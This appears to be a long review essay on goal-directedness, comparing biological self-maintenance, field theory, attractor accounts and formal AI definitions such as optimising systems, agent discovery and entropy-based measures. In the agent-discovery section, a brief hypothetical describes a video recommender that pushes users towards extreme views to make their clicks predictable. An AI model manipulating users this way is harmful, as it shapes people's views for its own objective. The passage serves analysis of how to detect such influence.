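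Hill and colleagues take for granted that organisms have survival goals, such as getting enough food, and do not try to explain where norms come from. Mossio and Bich's account could supply that explanation if it can deal with behaviour that doesn't help to maintain anything.

### Behaviour that doesn't maintain its owner

In autoimmune diseases, the immune system attacks the body's own cells as persistently as it would an infection. The philosophers Mohan Matthen and Edwin Levy argued in 1984 that Nagel would have to call this destruction the system's goal. Hill and colleagues reply that the goal is still to destroy infections. The immune system finds its targets by markers, and here it can't distinguish the body's markers from a germ's. The reply is convincing because we have independent evidence that fighting infections keeps animals alive.

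Pacific salmon die after they spawn, and a honeybee usually dies when it stings a person, but neither behaviour is a mistake. For self-sacrifice, Hill and colleagues suggest looking at the survival of the colony. Similarly, in 2011 Saborido, Mossio and Moreno treated parents and offspring as parts of one larger system that maintains itself. These approaches account for the bee and the salmon, but if we can enlarge the system whenever a behaviour harms the individual, almost any behaviour will count as maintaining something. Field theorists run the same risk when they zoom out far enough to treat a swarm of mosquitoes as a field.

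Human goals are even harder to explain by self-maintenance. Hobbes, for example, tried to square the circle, which did nothing to keep him alive. Barandiaran and colleagues could say that his habits as a thinker formed a self-sustaining network, but we would need evidence that those habits sustained one another. Hill and colleagues have a more concrete example of a standard separate from immediate survival. Young male zebra finches practise their fathers' song thousands of times. Neurons that release dopamine, a chemical involved in reward, become more active when an attempt comes closer to the father's version. The bird is correcting its song against a standard in its own brain, long before it uses the song in courtship.

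Another objection is that maintaining oneself is different from seeking something. A bacterium in a rich broth can maintain itself without looking for food. Bich accepts that the original account explained how a system has a goal but not how it pursues one, and he uses regulatory control to answer the objection.

The bacteria in Lee and McShea's channel present the opposite problem, because they were seeking an attractant they could not use as food. Read strictly, Barandiaran and colleagues' definition implies that these bacteria were not agents, although they swam just as they would have swum towards food. It makes more sense to say, with Hill and colleagues, that the attractant acted as a marker for food and the bacteria were making a mistake.

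The two camps disagree most clearly about lineages. McShea counts the Aldabra rails' loss of flight as goal-directed. But the rails did not make the island safe for flightless birds, and when people brought cats, the lineage could not restore the conditions it depended on. Individual birds maintained themselves for as long as they could, but the lineage lasted only as long as they reproduced.

Mossio and Bich acknowledge that biologists who explain purposes by natural selection also rely on a circle, in which a trait exists now because of what it did for earlier generations. That circle runs through the whole lineage, so Mossio and Bich think these biologists must accept that lineages have goals. They leave the question for later work and start with organisms because selection requires individuals that can already keep themselves alive.

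### Two swimmers

Babcock and McShea agree that the rail lineage doesn't direct itself. They consider agents a subset of goal-directed systems and explain the difference with two swimmers. A strong current carries one away from the beach despite their efforts to swim against it. The other swims out to escape the noise of children playing near the shore.

Both swimmers move away from the shore, and something outside them plays a part each time. But the current controls where the first swimmer goes, while the second swims away because they want peace and quiet. In field theory, this want is a field. The field and the parts it guides are both inside the swimmer, so the second swimmer is self-directed.

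The definition of control used here comes from Daniel Dennett, who attributed it to B. F. Skinner. *A* controls *B* if changes in *A* reliably show up as changes in *B*. Someone who throws dice causes the result but doesn't control it, because nothing the thrower wants or decides reliably affects which numbers come up. A system can therefore control itself even if earlier causes fully determine everything it does.

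Agency, on this account, increases with the share of control that lies inside the system. Oddly, this means that a bacterium wandering where there is no food gradient has more agency than one climbing a gradient, and a dung beetle has more agency with its eyes covered than when it can see the sky. Babcock and McShea accept both results. They think organisms do best by giving up some agency to their surroundings, since a bacterium that never follows a gradient will starve. They expect Alvaro Moreno and Mossio, who have also defended the self-maintenance view, to deny that the wandering bacterium's movements count as agency, because they don't help maintain it.

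The second swimmer is an awkward example for this theory, because the noise is an external field and should reduce the swimmer's agency. Babcock and McShea can reply that most of the control is still internal. Parkinson's tremor is a more serious problem. It comes from rhythmic activity that spans several brain regions and drives the muscles. This looks like a large internal pattern controlling smaller parts, yet nobody thinks the patient is directing the tremor. Barandiaran and colleagues can explain why, since the tremor doesn't follow any norm of the patient's.

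Part of the dispute between the two camps is about words. Bich distinguishes teleology from "directionality", which means merely converging on a final state. Much of what Babcock and McShea call goal-directed would be directional in his terms, and his "teleology" is closer to what they call agency. Both camps regard a bacterium climbing a food gradient as a minimal agent, and Babcock and McShea see no conflict in principle between closure and field theory.

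The accounts also differ on whether a hurricane has any agency. Babcock and McShea give it some, because its rotating winds direct the eye and the wall of cloud inside it, whereas Bich's requirement of regulatory control rules this out. Moreno and Mossio treat the food gradient as a trigger for the bacterium's behaviour, while Babcock and McShea treat it as guidance. The most important difference is that internal control provides no standard of failure. We can use it to establish that a swimmer's movements come from inside the swimmer, but not to judge whether they are going wrong.

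### Organisms modelled on machines

Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, criticises a long tradition of explaining organisms by comparing them to artefacts, mainly targeting Rosenblueth and colleagues' feedback account and the "teleonomy" of Pittendrigh and Mayr. A knife gets its purpose from the person who makes or uses it, while an organism's purposes are its own. Nahas argues that theories modelled on artefacts cannot explain this difference and have the order of explanation backwards, because artefacts have purposes only if some agent has goals.

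The criticism can be extended to field theory, whose defenders rely heavily on the examples of torpedoes, watches and self-driving cars. When the noise of whales draws a torpedo away from a ship, Lee and McShea treat the whales as a disturbance. But the whales' noise fills the water just as the ship's does, and the torpedo's mechanism responds to both. The ship is the goal and the whales are a distraction only because of what the crew that fired the torpedo wants.

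Field theorists can answer that they don't treat organisms as designed objects. They apply the same scheme to torpedoes, embryos and falling rocks, and it doesn't require a maker. This is a fair answer to the charge that they model organisms on artefacts, but it leaves open whose goal the torpedo is pursuing.

Nahas proposes that agents are systems that pursue a way of life, made up of many activities that fit together over the whole life cycle. This definition works well for salmon, whose way of life includes dying after spawning. It is less useful when we are unsure whether a system is an agent. Nahas builds on an "ecological" account that treats agency as something we can observe, and concedes that this account may leave it unclear which systems it applies to.

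### Whose end it is

In 1953 the philosopher Hans Jonas accused the cyberneticists of confusing serving a purpose with having one. Bich also distinguishes having a purpose from actively pursuing it. Both camps could use these distinctions, along with the weaker sense in which even a marble has an end.

A system *has an end* if it tends towards some outcome, as the marble tends towards the bottom of the bowl. It has *an end of its own* if its organisation, rather than a designer or observer, makes some outcomes count as success and others as failure. It *directs itself* towards an end if it adjusts its behaviour to reach that end.

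Having an end of its own and directing itself towards an end are separate properties of a system, and either can occur without the other. When a mother cat keeps her kitten warm, staying warm is the kitten's own end, but the mother is the one working towards it. A torpedo steers itself, but towards an end that belongs to its crew. A bacterium swimming towards food has both properties.

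## Whether a field or a constraint can itself be the goal

Writers on goal-directedness have used the word "goal", or come close to using it, for four different things. In the example of a hiker walking through fog to a mountain hut, the four correspond to the hut, the painted marks on the rocks that show the way, the gorge walls that prevent any large detour, and the cross on the hiker's map where the hut stands.

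The *end state* is the hiker being at the hut. The *guide* is the trail of marks, which corrects the hiker's course. The *limit* is the gorge, which rules out some routes. The *representation* is the cross on the map, which stands for the hut. Any of these can be missing while the others remain. If the hut burned down last night, the marks, the gorge and the cross are still there. If rain has washed off the marks, the end state is the same but harder to reach. And a hiker with no map can follow the marks to a hut they have never heard of.

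Most writers use "goal" to mean the end state, and *What does it mean to be an agent?* says so explicitly: "The end state itself is the goal." Principia Cybernetica's *Goal-directedness* also allows a goal to be a range of states, such as a body temperature between about 35 and 40 °C, or even a gradient. But this gradient ranks states from worse to better. A gradient of sugar in a dish is different, because the sugar is more concentrated at one end whether or not that is better for anything.

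### What field theorists say, and what they don't

Babcock and McShea treat the field as a guide to the goal. In their examples, the Earth's magnetic field guides a sea turtle to its goal, the beach, and the Milky Way guides a dung beetle whose goal is to get away from the dung pile. They add that a field is necessary for goal-directedness but not sufficient, because most things inside the Milky Way aren't guided by it. If the field were itself the goal, everything in the galaxy would have the same goal.

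So they do not simply equate the field with the goal. The idea is still tempting, because some of their examples have no other obvious goal. The turtle's goal could be the beach, but a group of animals whose average size drifts up from a lower limit has no particular size to reach. If McShea is right that such a trend is goal-directed, the limit is the only definite candidate for its goal.

There is also a decent argument for identifying the goal with the field. A goal is supposed to explain behaviour, which is a problem if the goal lies in the future. The field exists in the present, and it explains why the system recovers from errors. If someone moves the sugar to the other end of the dish, the bacteria's destination changes too.

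This shows that the field helps to cause the result, but something can help to cause a result without being the goal. Turning the dial on a thermostat changes the temperature at which the room settles, but the goal is that temperature, not the dial. Similarly, the hiker follows the painted marks in order to reach the hut.

### One field, opposite ends

A lamp in a dark kitchen attracts a moth and drives away a cockroach. Both animals are in the same light, so the light alone can't determine where either one goes.

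The point is easy to put in symbols. Let *c* be the brightness at position *x*, and suppose an animal moves along a line at the speed

d*x*/d*t* = *k* · d*c*/d*x*.

If *k* is positive, the animal heads for the brightest place, as the moth does. If *k* is negative, it heads for the darkest, as the cockroach does. A kitchen chair has a *k* of zero. A third animal might prefer a medium brightness *c*\*, in which case

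d*x*/d*t* = *k*(*c*\* − *c*) · d*c*/d*x*,

and with a positive *k* it settles wherever the brightness equals *c*\*. The same lamp therefore allows at least three different ends. Nothing about *c* tells us the value of *k* or *c*\*, which depend on the animal.

Lifeless things behave the same way. A cork released underwater rises and a marble sinks, although the gravity and the water are the same for both.

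It seems better for field theorists to say that the field and the mechanism determine the goal together. This fits their view of the field as a guide, though not their stronger claim that only the field directs. They could instead reply that something counts as a field only in relation to the thing it guides, so the moth and the cockroach are in two different fields. But there is only one lamp, and the "two fields" differ only because the animals do.

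### Limits, and goals that nothing could miss

A speed limit of 30 rules out driving at 40, but it doesn't make anyone want to drive at 25. Limits on body size likewise rule out some sizes without favouring any of the sizes they allow. If a lineage's size changes at random between a smallest and a largest value, in the long run it spends equal time at every size in between, and half as much at each extreme.

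In *Goal Directedness, Chemical Organizations, and Cybernetic Mechanisms*, Busseniers, Veloz and Heylighen (2021) suggest that a goal lowers a system's entropy by making some states more probable than others. They don't present lower entropy as a sufficient test for a goal, and it can't be one, because a wall that cuts off half the possible states also lowers the entropy.

Many real goals can also be met anywhere within a range, which weakens the objection from limits. The hiker will be happy anywhere in the hut, and a healthy body doesn't have to be at exactly 37 °C. But a body that gets too cold shivers and warms up again, whereas a lineage that falls below the smallest possible size is extinct.

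A more serious problem is that a goal has to be something the system could lack, and no system can lack a field that is already everywhere. If the Earth's magnetic field were the turtle's goal, the turtle would have reached it before it started swimming, and would have succeeded even if it drowned a hundred miles from the beach.

Some gradients do meet this condition. *E. coli* pumps protons out through its membrane, and the protons flowing back in help to make ATP and turn the motors of its flagella. The cell would soon lose this proton gradient if it stopped pumping, so it makes sense to call maintaining the gradient one of the cell's ends. The gradient of food that guides the cell's swimming, by contrast, would exist without the cell.

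This suggests that a gradient or a constraint can be a goal if the system has to work to maintain or restore it, but not merely because it affects what the system does. Three recent accounts treat dynamics or constraints as goals, and their problems arise mostly where they leave out that work.

### Goals as attractors

*The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness* (Heylighen, 2022) defines a goal as an attractor that is far from equilibrium. An attractor's *basin* is the set of states from which the system moves to it. If a disturbance leaves the system inside the basin, the same dynamics that brought the system to the attractor bring it back. Persistence and plasticity both follow from this.

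They also follow for cooling coffee, which is why Heylighen adds "far from equilibrium". According to Principia Cybernetica, a goal takes work to reach and keep, and this requirement also separates targeted processes from terminal ones. Busseniers and colleagues use it to exclude a ball at the bottom of a pit. They also compare a leaf, which goes wherever the wind blows it, with a sailing boat, which can use the wind to zigzag against it.

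Their paper models how such systems could arise from chemistry. If substance A turns into B, B turns into C, and C turns back into B, then A runs out because nothing makes it, but B and C go on producing each other. A circle like this can last only if it replaces at least as much as it uses. In a network where it takes two A's to make one B and each B makes only one A, 64 A's become 32, then 16, and soon almost none are left.

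But the model doesn't include energy, so it doesn't distinguish a goal from an equilibrium. B turning into C while C turns into B also describes an ordinary reversible reaction in a sealed bottle. At equilibrium, that reaction does no work, yet it satisfies the formal definition of self-maintenance.

Attractors are more useful for working out what a system's goal is. In *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent*, Cool, Hartl and colleagues (2026) studied Lenia, a computer simulation in which each cell of a grid updates its value according to the values around it. Some patterns in Lenia hold their shape while they glide across the grid. The researchers tested four such patterns on grids with some regions blanked out, so that no information came from those regions. Three tended to turn away from the blank regions or skirt their edges, although nobody had designed them to. The fourth usually died on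 contact.

Cool and colleagues think the patterns' more basic goal is to preserve their shape, although an observer counting moves might conclude that it was to avoid blank regions. They blanked out tiny patches of the patterns themselves and found that large turns happened only after long recoveries with a lot of distortion. A pattern's attractor fixes its shape but leaves its position and direction free, so a pattern distorted by a blank patch can recover its shape but end up facing another way. The experiment separates two candidate goals that go together in ordinary runs, just as shining a lamp on plankton in a tank with no fish separates reaching dim light from staying safe.

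### Is death the goal of life?

Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, describe the best-known problem with treating attractors as goals: if a goal is whatever state a system ends up in, no system ever fails, and the main goal of every living thing is to die. *Cybernetic Principles of Aging and Rejuvenation* (2014) does describe death as the final attractor, defining an attractor as a region that a system can enter but not leave.

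Heylighen's definition can exclude death as a goal, because a dead body runs down to equilibrium. Illness is harder to exclude. When a heart goes into fibrillation, waves of electrical activity circulate through the muscle, which quivers instead of pumping. The pattern uses energy, sustains itself for a while and can survive a weak electric shock, which is why doctors need a strong one. It looks much like a far-from-equilibrium attractor, but nobody would call it the heart's goal.

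A natural repair is to require that the attractor keep the organism alive. *A Matter of Time* (2026) does something like this by defining goal-directedness as the tendency of an autonomous organisation to maintain, recover or create the conditions it needs to survive. It also notes that a system can do so just by returning to an attractor, without anticipating anything. This requirement correctly excludes fibrillation. But survival now determines which attractors count, and the attractor only describes how the system reaches its goal, so the account has become a version of the self-maintenance view.

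*The Deliberation Model of Organismic Agency*, by the philosopher Desmond, attacks attractor accounts from another side. Suppose an organism's behaviour *B* depends on everything it senses, Γ, according to some rule:

*B* = *f*(Γ)

Desmond argues that if natural selection produced the rule, the organism no more causes its own behaviour than a robot lawnmower does, even though the rule may well lead it to an attractor from many starting points. On his view, an organism acts for itself only when its inherited goals don't settle what to do. A gazelle that is grazing as a lion approaches has a reason to stay and a reason to run. Evolution may not have supplied a rule for that moment, so the gazelle has to weigh one goal against the other.

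This is an objection to equating goal-directedness with agency. It leaves Heylighen's definition of a goal mostly intact, since Desmond doesn't deny that the lawnmower heads for something. An attractor theorist could also describe the gazelle as a system near the ridge between two basins, one for feeding and one for fleeing. Desmond's own model has the same problem with lifeless things as the attractor account, since a rock balanced on a precipice also "chooses" between two ways to fall. He answers that Newton's laws already determine which way the rock falls. This answer is weak because physical laws apply to the gazelle too.

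### A capsule that rebuilds itself

García-Valdecasas and Deacon (2024), in *Origins of biological teleology*, come closest to saying that a constraint can be a goal. They write that the target of a teleological process is "a constraint, not some thing". An acorn grows into an oak, but the positions of the branches aren't fixed in advance, so the acorn's end is a limited range of forms.

They need a simple system that brings about such an end, and they use a model that Deacon has been developing since 2006. The "autogen" is an imaginary particle, simpler than a virus, which they believe chemists could test:

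1. Two catalysts make each other. One turns a raw material into the second, and the second turns another raw material into the first, so both become more common.
2. One of these reactions also produces a by-product whose molecules fit together into a closed shell, like the shell of a virus.
3. Shells grow fastest where the catalysts are busiest, so they tend to enclose some of them.
4. Inside the closed shell the reactions stop, and the particle does nothing.
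5. If something breaks the shell in a place with plenty of raw material, the catalysts start working again. They make more catalysts and more shell, until a new shell closes around them.

Each process would end itself if it ran alone. The catalysts would use up their materials and drift apart, and the shell would run out of building blocks. But the shell keeps the catalysts together, and the catalysts supply the shell's building blocks. García-Valdecasas and Deacon call this mutual dependence a *hologenic constraint*. The constraint can survive many rounds of damage and repair while new molecules replace the old ones.

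They claim that this constraint also *represents* the end, in the sense in which biologists say that a DNA sequence represents a protein, with no mind involved. The constraint exists before the damage, it channels the repair, and the repaired particle has it again. A growing crystal also repeats a pattern, but they don't think the crystal represents anything, because it does no work to counter a disruption.

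Unlike the turtle's magnetic field, the autogen meets the condition. Its constraint exists only as long as the particle can rebuild itself, and if the catalysts scatter too far after a break, the constraint is permanently lost. The autogen also does more than a self-sealing tyre, whose liquid sealant plugs a puncture but never makes more sealant.

The claim about representation is much harder to accept. The cross on the hiker's map still stands for the hut after the hut has burned down, and a salmon can still head for a stream that has dried up. The autogen's constraint can't outlast its goal in this way, because the goal is for that same constraint to continue. García-Valdecasas and Deacon say that the constraint persists even while the particle is in pieces. If so, the constraint never stands for something missing, and the particle can't be mistaken about its goal, though it can lose it.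 It would be simpler to say that the autogen maintains a constraint, and to leave representation for systems that can get things wrong.

### Goals that dissolve when reached

Keeping a constraint in existence is a plausible goal for a bacterium, but it is a poor model for wanting a drink, because you stop wanting a drink once you have had one. Formal definitions can exclude temporary goals like this. *Laws, Causation and Dynamics at Different Levels* (2014) treats a goal state as an attractor by requiring that an individual who enters it stays there forever and never changes goals afterwards, which would rule out almost everything people want.

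Barandiaran and Rama describe goals as second-order constraints. The first-order constraints are habits and skills, such as walking or grasping, which shape an agent's movements. A goal shapes which of these the agent uses, and when. It acts as a temporary attractor, and once the agent satisfies it, the whole attractor landscape changes.

They illustrate this with a ball on an elastic sheet. On a rigid surface, the ball rolls into an existing valley. On the sheet, the ball's weight changes the slopes as it moves, so its path helps create the place where it ends up. They warn against thinking of the agent as the ball, because the agent's organisation also stretches and props up the sheet.

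On this account, goals are nested. For example, a guest at a party wants ginger ale in a particular kind of glass. There is none in the refrigerator or the pantry, and the nearby shop doesn't have the right brand, but a café does. The glass isn't in the cabinet, but the guest finds it by the sink. After each failure, the guest tries another way of meeting the same goal. If every way had failed, the guest would have had to give up the drink and find another way to meet the higher goal of feeling at home. The highest goal is to maintain the whole web of habits that makes the agent who they are.

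They answer their own objection about death by saying that an agent fails when it stops acting and its goal remains unsatisfied. We can recognise failure because the agent then tries again, changes its method or abandons the goal in a way that makes sense given its other goals, though blind repetition doesn't count. Ehring's bird of prey, which always wounds its victims but never kills them, would presumably count as failing if it kept adjusting its strike.

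Some goals are impossible to reach from the start. A musician might train for years to play in a concert hall that no longer exists, and Barandiaran and Rama say that the hall can still work as an attractor. But the musician can never get there, so the hall isn't an attractor in the mathematical sense. Something in the musician has to make the training about that hall and not another one, and the obvious candidate is again a representation. Barandiaran and Rama decline to give a precise mathematical description of goals, so it is unclear how an experimenter would tell a second-order constraint from a strong habit.

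Preserving habits is also a problematic choice of highest goal, because a smoker who wants to quit is trying to destroy a habit. Quitting may protect the rest of the smoker's way of life, but some people want to leave almost everything about their old lives behind.

### Six cases, four accounts

The table below applies four accounts to the most troublesome cases. Verdicts in plain type come from defenders of the account, and verdicts in italics are inferences from what those defenders say.

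Some of these inferences are uncertain. Feedback excludes the marble only if it requires a sensor, and Rosenblueth and Wiener were willing to include a compass needle. A ratchet keeps entering states it can't leave, which fits one definition of an attractor, but Heylighen's account requires a system to recover lost progress, and a ratchet doesn't. A convection cell is far from equilibrium and recovers from gentle stirring, but it does nothing to maintain its heat supply. The self-maintenance verdicts on the trend and the ratchet apply only to the rise in size or number of parts, and Mossio and Bich leave open whether a lineage can have goals of some other kind.

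| Case | Feedback | Field theory | Attractor far from equilibrium | Self-maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marble in a bowl | *No, if a sensor is required* | Yes, minimally | No | *No* |
| Trend away from a lower limit | *No* | Yes, if the limit is physical | *No* | *No* |
| Ratchet | *No* | Yes | *Unclear* | *No* |
| Convection cell | *No* | *Yes, weakly* | *Borderline* | *No* |
| Thermostat | Yes | *Yes* | Yes, but the goal comes from its designer | *No goal of its own* |
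| Bacterium swimming to food | *Yes* | Yes | Yes | Yes |

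## Formal definitions in AI research

AI researchers usually describe goals with two mathematical tools. A *policy* is the rule, possibly random, that a system uses to pick actions based on what it observes. A thermostat's policy might be to turn the heater on below 20 °C and off above it. A *utility function* gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. The homeowner might give a room at 20 °C a utility of 0 and subtract 1 for every degree above or below that.

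We can then ask how well a policy serves a utility function without knowing whether the system has a mind. But this isn't enough to determine which systems have goals, since a rock that lies still perfectly serves any utility function that rewards lying still. Four definitions from 2018 onwards address this problem in different ways, and they lead to different conclusions about both the marble and the thermostat.

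### Reaching a target from a wide basin

*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an *optimising system* as one that tends to move into a small set of target states from anywhere in a larger set, its basin of attraction, and keeps doing so despite disturbances. The wide basin corresponds to plasticity, and the recovery from disturbances to persistence. Flint notes that this definition is very close to the idea of an attractor.

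One of Flint's examples is a short program that finds the square root of 2. It starts with a guess, *x* = 1, and repeatedly moves the guess downhill on the function (*x*² − 2)², which is zero at √2. The slope at 1 is −4 and each step is a thousandth of the slope, so the next guess is 1.004. If someone overwrites the guess with 3 while the program is running, it still reaches √2. The basin of guesses that lead to √2 doesn't include every number, although Flint assumes it does. From −1 the program goes to −√2, where the function is also zero, and at 0 it stops because the slope is zero.

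A ball in a valley is an optimising system too, though a weak one. Flint compares it with a ball accompanied by a robot that is tasked with getting it to the bottom. A barrier on the slope would stop the ball alone, but the robot can lift the ball over it. The pair can therefore recover from more kinds of disturbance, a criterion Nagel also used to grade goal-directedness. The robot also makes the system more fragile in one way, because a tiny change to its memory could disable it or make it carry the ball to the top.

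Flint calls the ease of changing a system's target *retargetability*, and suggests it may be related to agency. A house with a thermostat is an optimising system by this definition, and it is easy to retarget because a small turn of the dial sets a new target temperature. The marble is harder to retarget because someone would have to reshape the bowl.

Whether a target is "small" depends on how we describe the system. Flint says that the universe as a whole barely qualifies, although it is running down towards equilibrium, because equilibrium states make up nearly all its possible states and so aren't a small target. Something similar is true of the marble. Friction turns its energy into heat, and the atoms have far more possible positions and speeds when the marble is at rest in a slightly warmer bowl than when it is on the rim of a cooler one. The marble's target is small only if we describe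 the system by the marble's position and ignore the atoms.

In *Bottle caps aren't optimisers*, Filan (2018) argues against a simpler definition, under which a system optimises something if there is much more of it than there would be if the system were absent or did something random. Far more water stays in a bottle with a cap than without one, but the cap is just a rigid object. Filan's liver greatly increases his bank balance, since he couldn't earn money without it, but nobody would say that it is optimising his bank balance. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, he adds that some real optimisers fail the same test. For example, if a house has a spare thermostat that takes over when the first one breaks, removing the first makes no difference to the temperature, even though the first was the one controlling it.

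Flint's definition excludes the bottle cap because the water starts inside the bottle and stays there, so the target is no smaller than the basin, and because a drop that gets out has no tendency to return. As for the liver, Flint thinks it is a mistake to ask which part of a system does the optimising, just as it is a mistake to ask whether the planet or the star is doing the orbiting. This makes sense for a tree, which can regrow from a stump, but is less helpful to someone who has to decide which part of a computer system to switch off.

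### Acting differently in a different world

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world. They wanted a way to find the agent within a larger system and to exclude objects that produce a result only by accident. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water as well as a plug would, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

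Their example is a mouse in the middle of three icy squares. Nine times in ten, the cheese is on the right. The mouse goes where it chooses three times in four, and otherwise slips the opposite way. If it chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

and if it chooses left, its chance is 0.30. Now suppose the ice gets worse and the mouse slips three times in four. The two chances swap, so a mouse that has had time to learn about the ice should start choosing left. If it does, it was choosing right because of where that led.

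A further experiment can separate the mouse's goal from its means by making the cheese appear at random, wherever the mouse is standing. If the mouse then stops adjusting to changes in the ice, its position mattered only as a way of getting cheese. Counting moves towards a candidate goal, as Lee and McShea do, could not show whether the mouse sought the position for itself or for the cheese.

The marble fails the test. If someone builds a ridge halfway down the bowl, rolling downhill no longer leads to the bottom, but the marble still rolls downhill and gets stuck behind the ridge.

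The thermostat on its own doesn't qualify as an agent either, because it doesn't adapt when its actions have different effects. Kenton and colleagues imagine that someone changes the heater so that it cools the room. In a cold room, the thermostat still switches it on and makes the room colder. But the designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the change, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. They say the same about most programs trained by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with rewards. The finished policy usually can't adapt, but training in a different world would have produced a different policy.

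If a nutrient became poisonous, a single *E. coli* bacterium would presumably keep swimming towards it, while natural selection would favour cells that turned away. Under this definition, the agent would be the lineage together with natural selection, which is closer to McShea's view than to Mossio and Bich's. The worm *C. elegans* can learn to avoid a smell that used to attract it, so it would count as an agent by itself.

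Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, examine only the machine itself, not its history. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a problem in which someone makes a series of decisions without seeing everything relevant. They ask whether we can consistently interpret the machine's inner states as beliefs about the hidden facts in such a problem. If a freak accident produced an exact copy of a factory-made thermostat, Biehl and Virgo would have to treat the two alike. Kenton and colleagues could treat them differently if they took the creation process into account.

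Their test can also reveal influence that a designer has overlooked. Suppose the designer of a video recommendation program worries that it will push users towards extreme views because that makes their clicks easier to predict. To prevent this, the designer makes the program maximise the clicks predicted by a model of the user instead of the actual clicks. But if the model learned from past users' reactions to recommendations, a change in how videos sway people would change the model, and then the program's policy. The program is therefore still influencing people in a goal-directed way, according to the test.

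### Agent or device?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that whether something has goals depends on how best to predict it. From the *physical stance*, we predict its behavior by applying the laws of physics to its parts. From the *design stance*, we assume it will work as its designer intended. From the *intentional stance*, we treat it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires and ask what such an agent would do. A chess player facing a computer takes the intentional stance by looking for the computer's best move instead of calculating voltages. On Dennett's view, we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it.

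Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn this into a calculation. A *device* is a system described by its responses to inputs, and an *agent* is one described by what it is trying to achieve. Let *M*<sub>d</sub> be the probability that a weighted mixture of device models gives to the observed behaviour, and *M*<sub>a</sub> the same for agent models. If the two kinds of system are equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives

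*P*(agent | behaviour) = *M*<sub>a</sub> / (*M*<sub>a</sub> + *M*<sub>d</sub>).

In the most general version, a device model that takes *ℓ* bits to write down gets a weight of 2<sup>−*ℓ*</sup>, so shorter descriptions count for more.

A falling stone is a device, because Newton's laws predict its parabola directly, while saying that it wants to reach the ground would leave the parabola unexplained. The marble is a device for the same reason. The thermostat is on the borderline, because "heat when it's cold" and "keep the room near 20 °C" are about equally simple. The network that picks moves in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is at the other extreme. It can play well by reacting to the current position, without searching ahead. Describing it as a device would take a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" takes a few words.

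Orseau and colleagues tried their method on a triangle moving around a grid that contained four coloured balloons. The agent models assumed that the triangle was heading for one of the balloons and sometimes made mistakes. The device models chose each move from the previous move and whatever was in the next square. These odds follow from the probabilities they report:

| What the triangle did | Better explanation | Odds |
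|---|---|---:|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 250 million to 1 |
| Went straight to a balloon | Agent | About 940 to 1 |
| Took 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | Agent | About 98,000 to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | About 12 to 1 |

A triangle's roundabout route to a balloon gave stronger evidence of agency than a direct one. The method measures how confident an observer should be that something is an agent, and a longer path provides more evidence, so the result doesn't mean that a triangle that takes detours is more goal-directed. The random walker counts as a device mainly because the only two categories are agent and device.

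The result can also depend heavily on which agents the observer considers. On another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. The odds are about a trillion to one that it was a device if agents can't switch goals, but about 700 trillion to one that it was an agent if they can. The first triangle might also have looked like an agent if "keep running in circles" had been among the four possible goals.

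Kenton and colleagues object that this method considers only what a system actually does, so it could mistake the rock in the pipe for an agent. They add that it can't work well for a system that makes a single yes-or-no choice, because no description can be much shorter than the choice itself.

A deeper difficulty, which Orseau and colleagues point out, is that an observer with unlimited computing time could describe any agent as a device by adding a fixed-length program that works out the best action for each goal. Describing it as an agent could then save only a limited number of bits, however long the observer watched it. So observers call things agents partly because their own computing time is limited. Orseau and colleagues accept this, and call their probability subjective.

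### Measuring goal-directedness in bits

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, also start from Dennett, but they give each system a score for a particular goal. They call it *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG. It takes three steps to calculate:

1. Choose a utility function *U*.
2. For each average utility that some policy could achieve, find the policy that achieves it while otherwise being as random as possible. The result is a set of models of something pursuing *U*, from very incompetent to perfect.
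3. Find the model in this set that best predicts the system's actions, and measure how much better it does than blind guessing.

For a single decision, the formula is

MEG<sub>*U*</sub>(*π*) = max<sub>*π*′</sub> E<sub>*π*</sub>[log *π*′(*D* | *S*) − log(1/*n*)].

Here *π* is the system's actual policy, *π*′ is one of the models, *D* is the action, *S* is what the system observes, and *n* is the number of available actions. E<sub>*π*</sub> means the average over what the system actually does. The score is in bits if the logarithms are to base 2.

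Suppose a mouse sees cheese on its left or its right, each equally often, and turns towards it 9 times in 10. Getting the cheese has a utility of 1 and missing it has a utility of −1. The models turn towards the cheese with probability

e<sup>*β*</sup> / (e<sup>*β*</sup> + e<sup>−*β*</sup>),

where *β* measures competence. The best model of this mouse also turns towards the cheese 9 times in 10, which makes *β* equal to ln 3, or about 1.1. The score is

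0.9 log<sub>2</sub> 0.9 + 0.1 log<sub>2</sub> 0.1 − log<sub>2</sub> ½ ≈ −0.14 − 0.33 + 1 = 0.53 bits.

A mouse that always turns towards the cheese scores 1 bit, and one that does so half the time scores 0. In MacDermott and colleagues' own example, the mouse turns towards the cheese 8 times in 10 and scores 0.28 bits, which they report as 0.19 because they use natural logarithms.

Each bit doubles the odds in favour of the best model over random movement. Ten trials with the first mouse give 5.3 bits on average, or odds of about 40 to 1. Something that moves the right way 52 times in 100, like the *E. coli* in the channel, scores about 0.001 bits per move, so it needs nearly 900 moves to collect one bit.

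A mouse that turns away from the cheese 9 times in 10 also scores 0.53, because the measure counts reliable avoidance as well as reliable pursuit. MacDermott and colleagues mention that scores for avoidance could be made negative.

The marble's score depends on which moves were possible. If it could move either left or right and always moves towards the bottom, it scores 1 bit per move, which is more than the mouse scores. But a marble on a slope arguably has only one possible move, in which case *n* is 1, nothing can beat blind guessing, and the score is 0. The thermostat is easier to score because its heater can be either on or off. If it always picks the right setting to keep the room near 20 °C, it scores 1 bit per decision.

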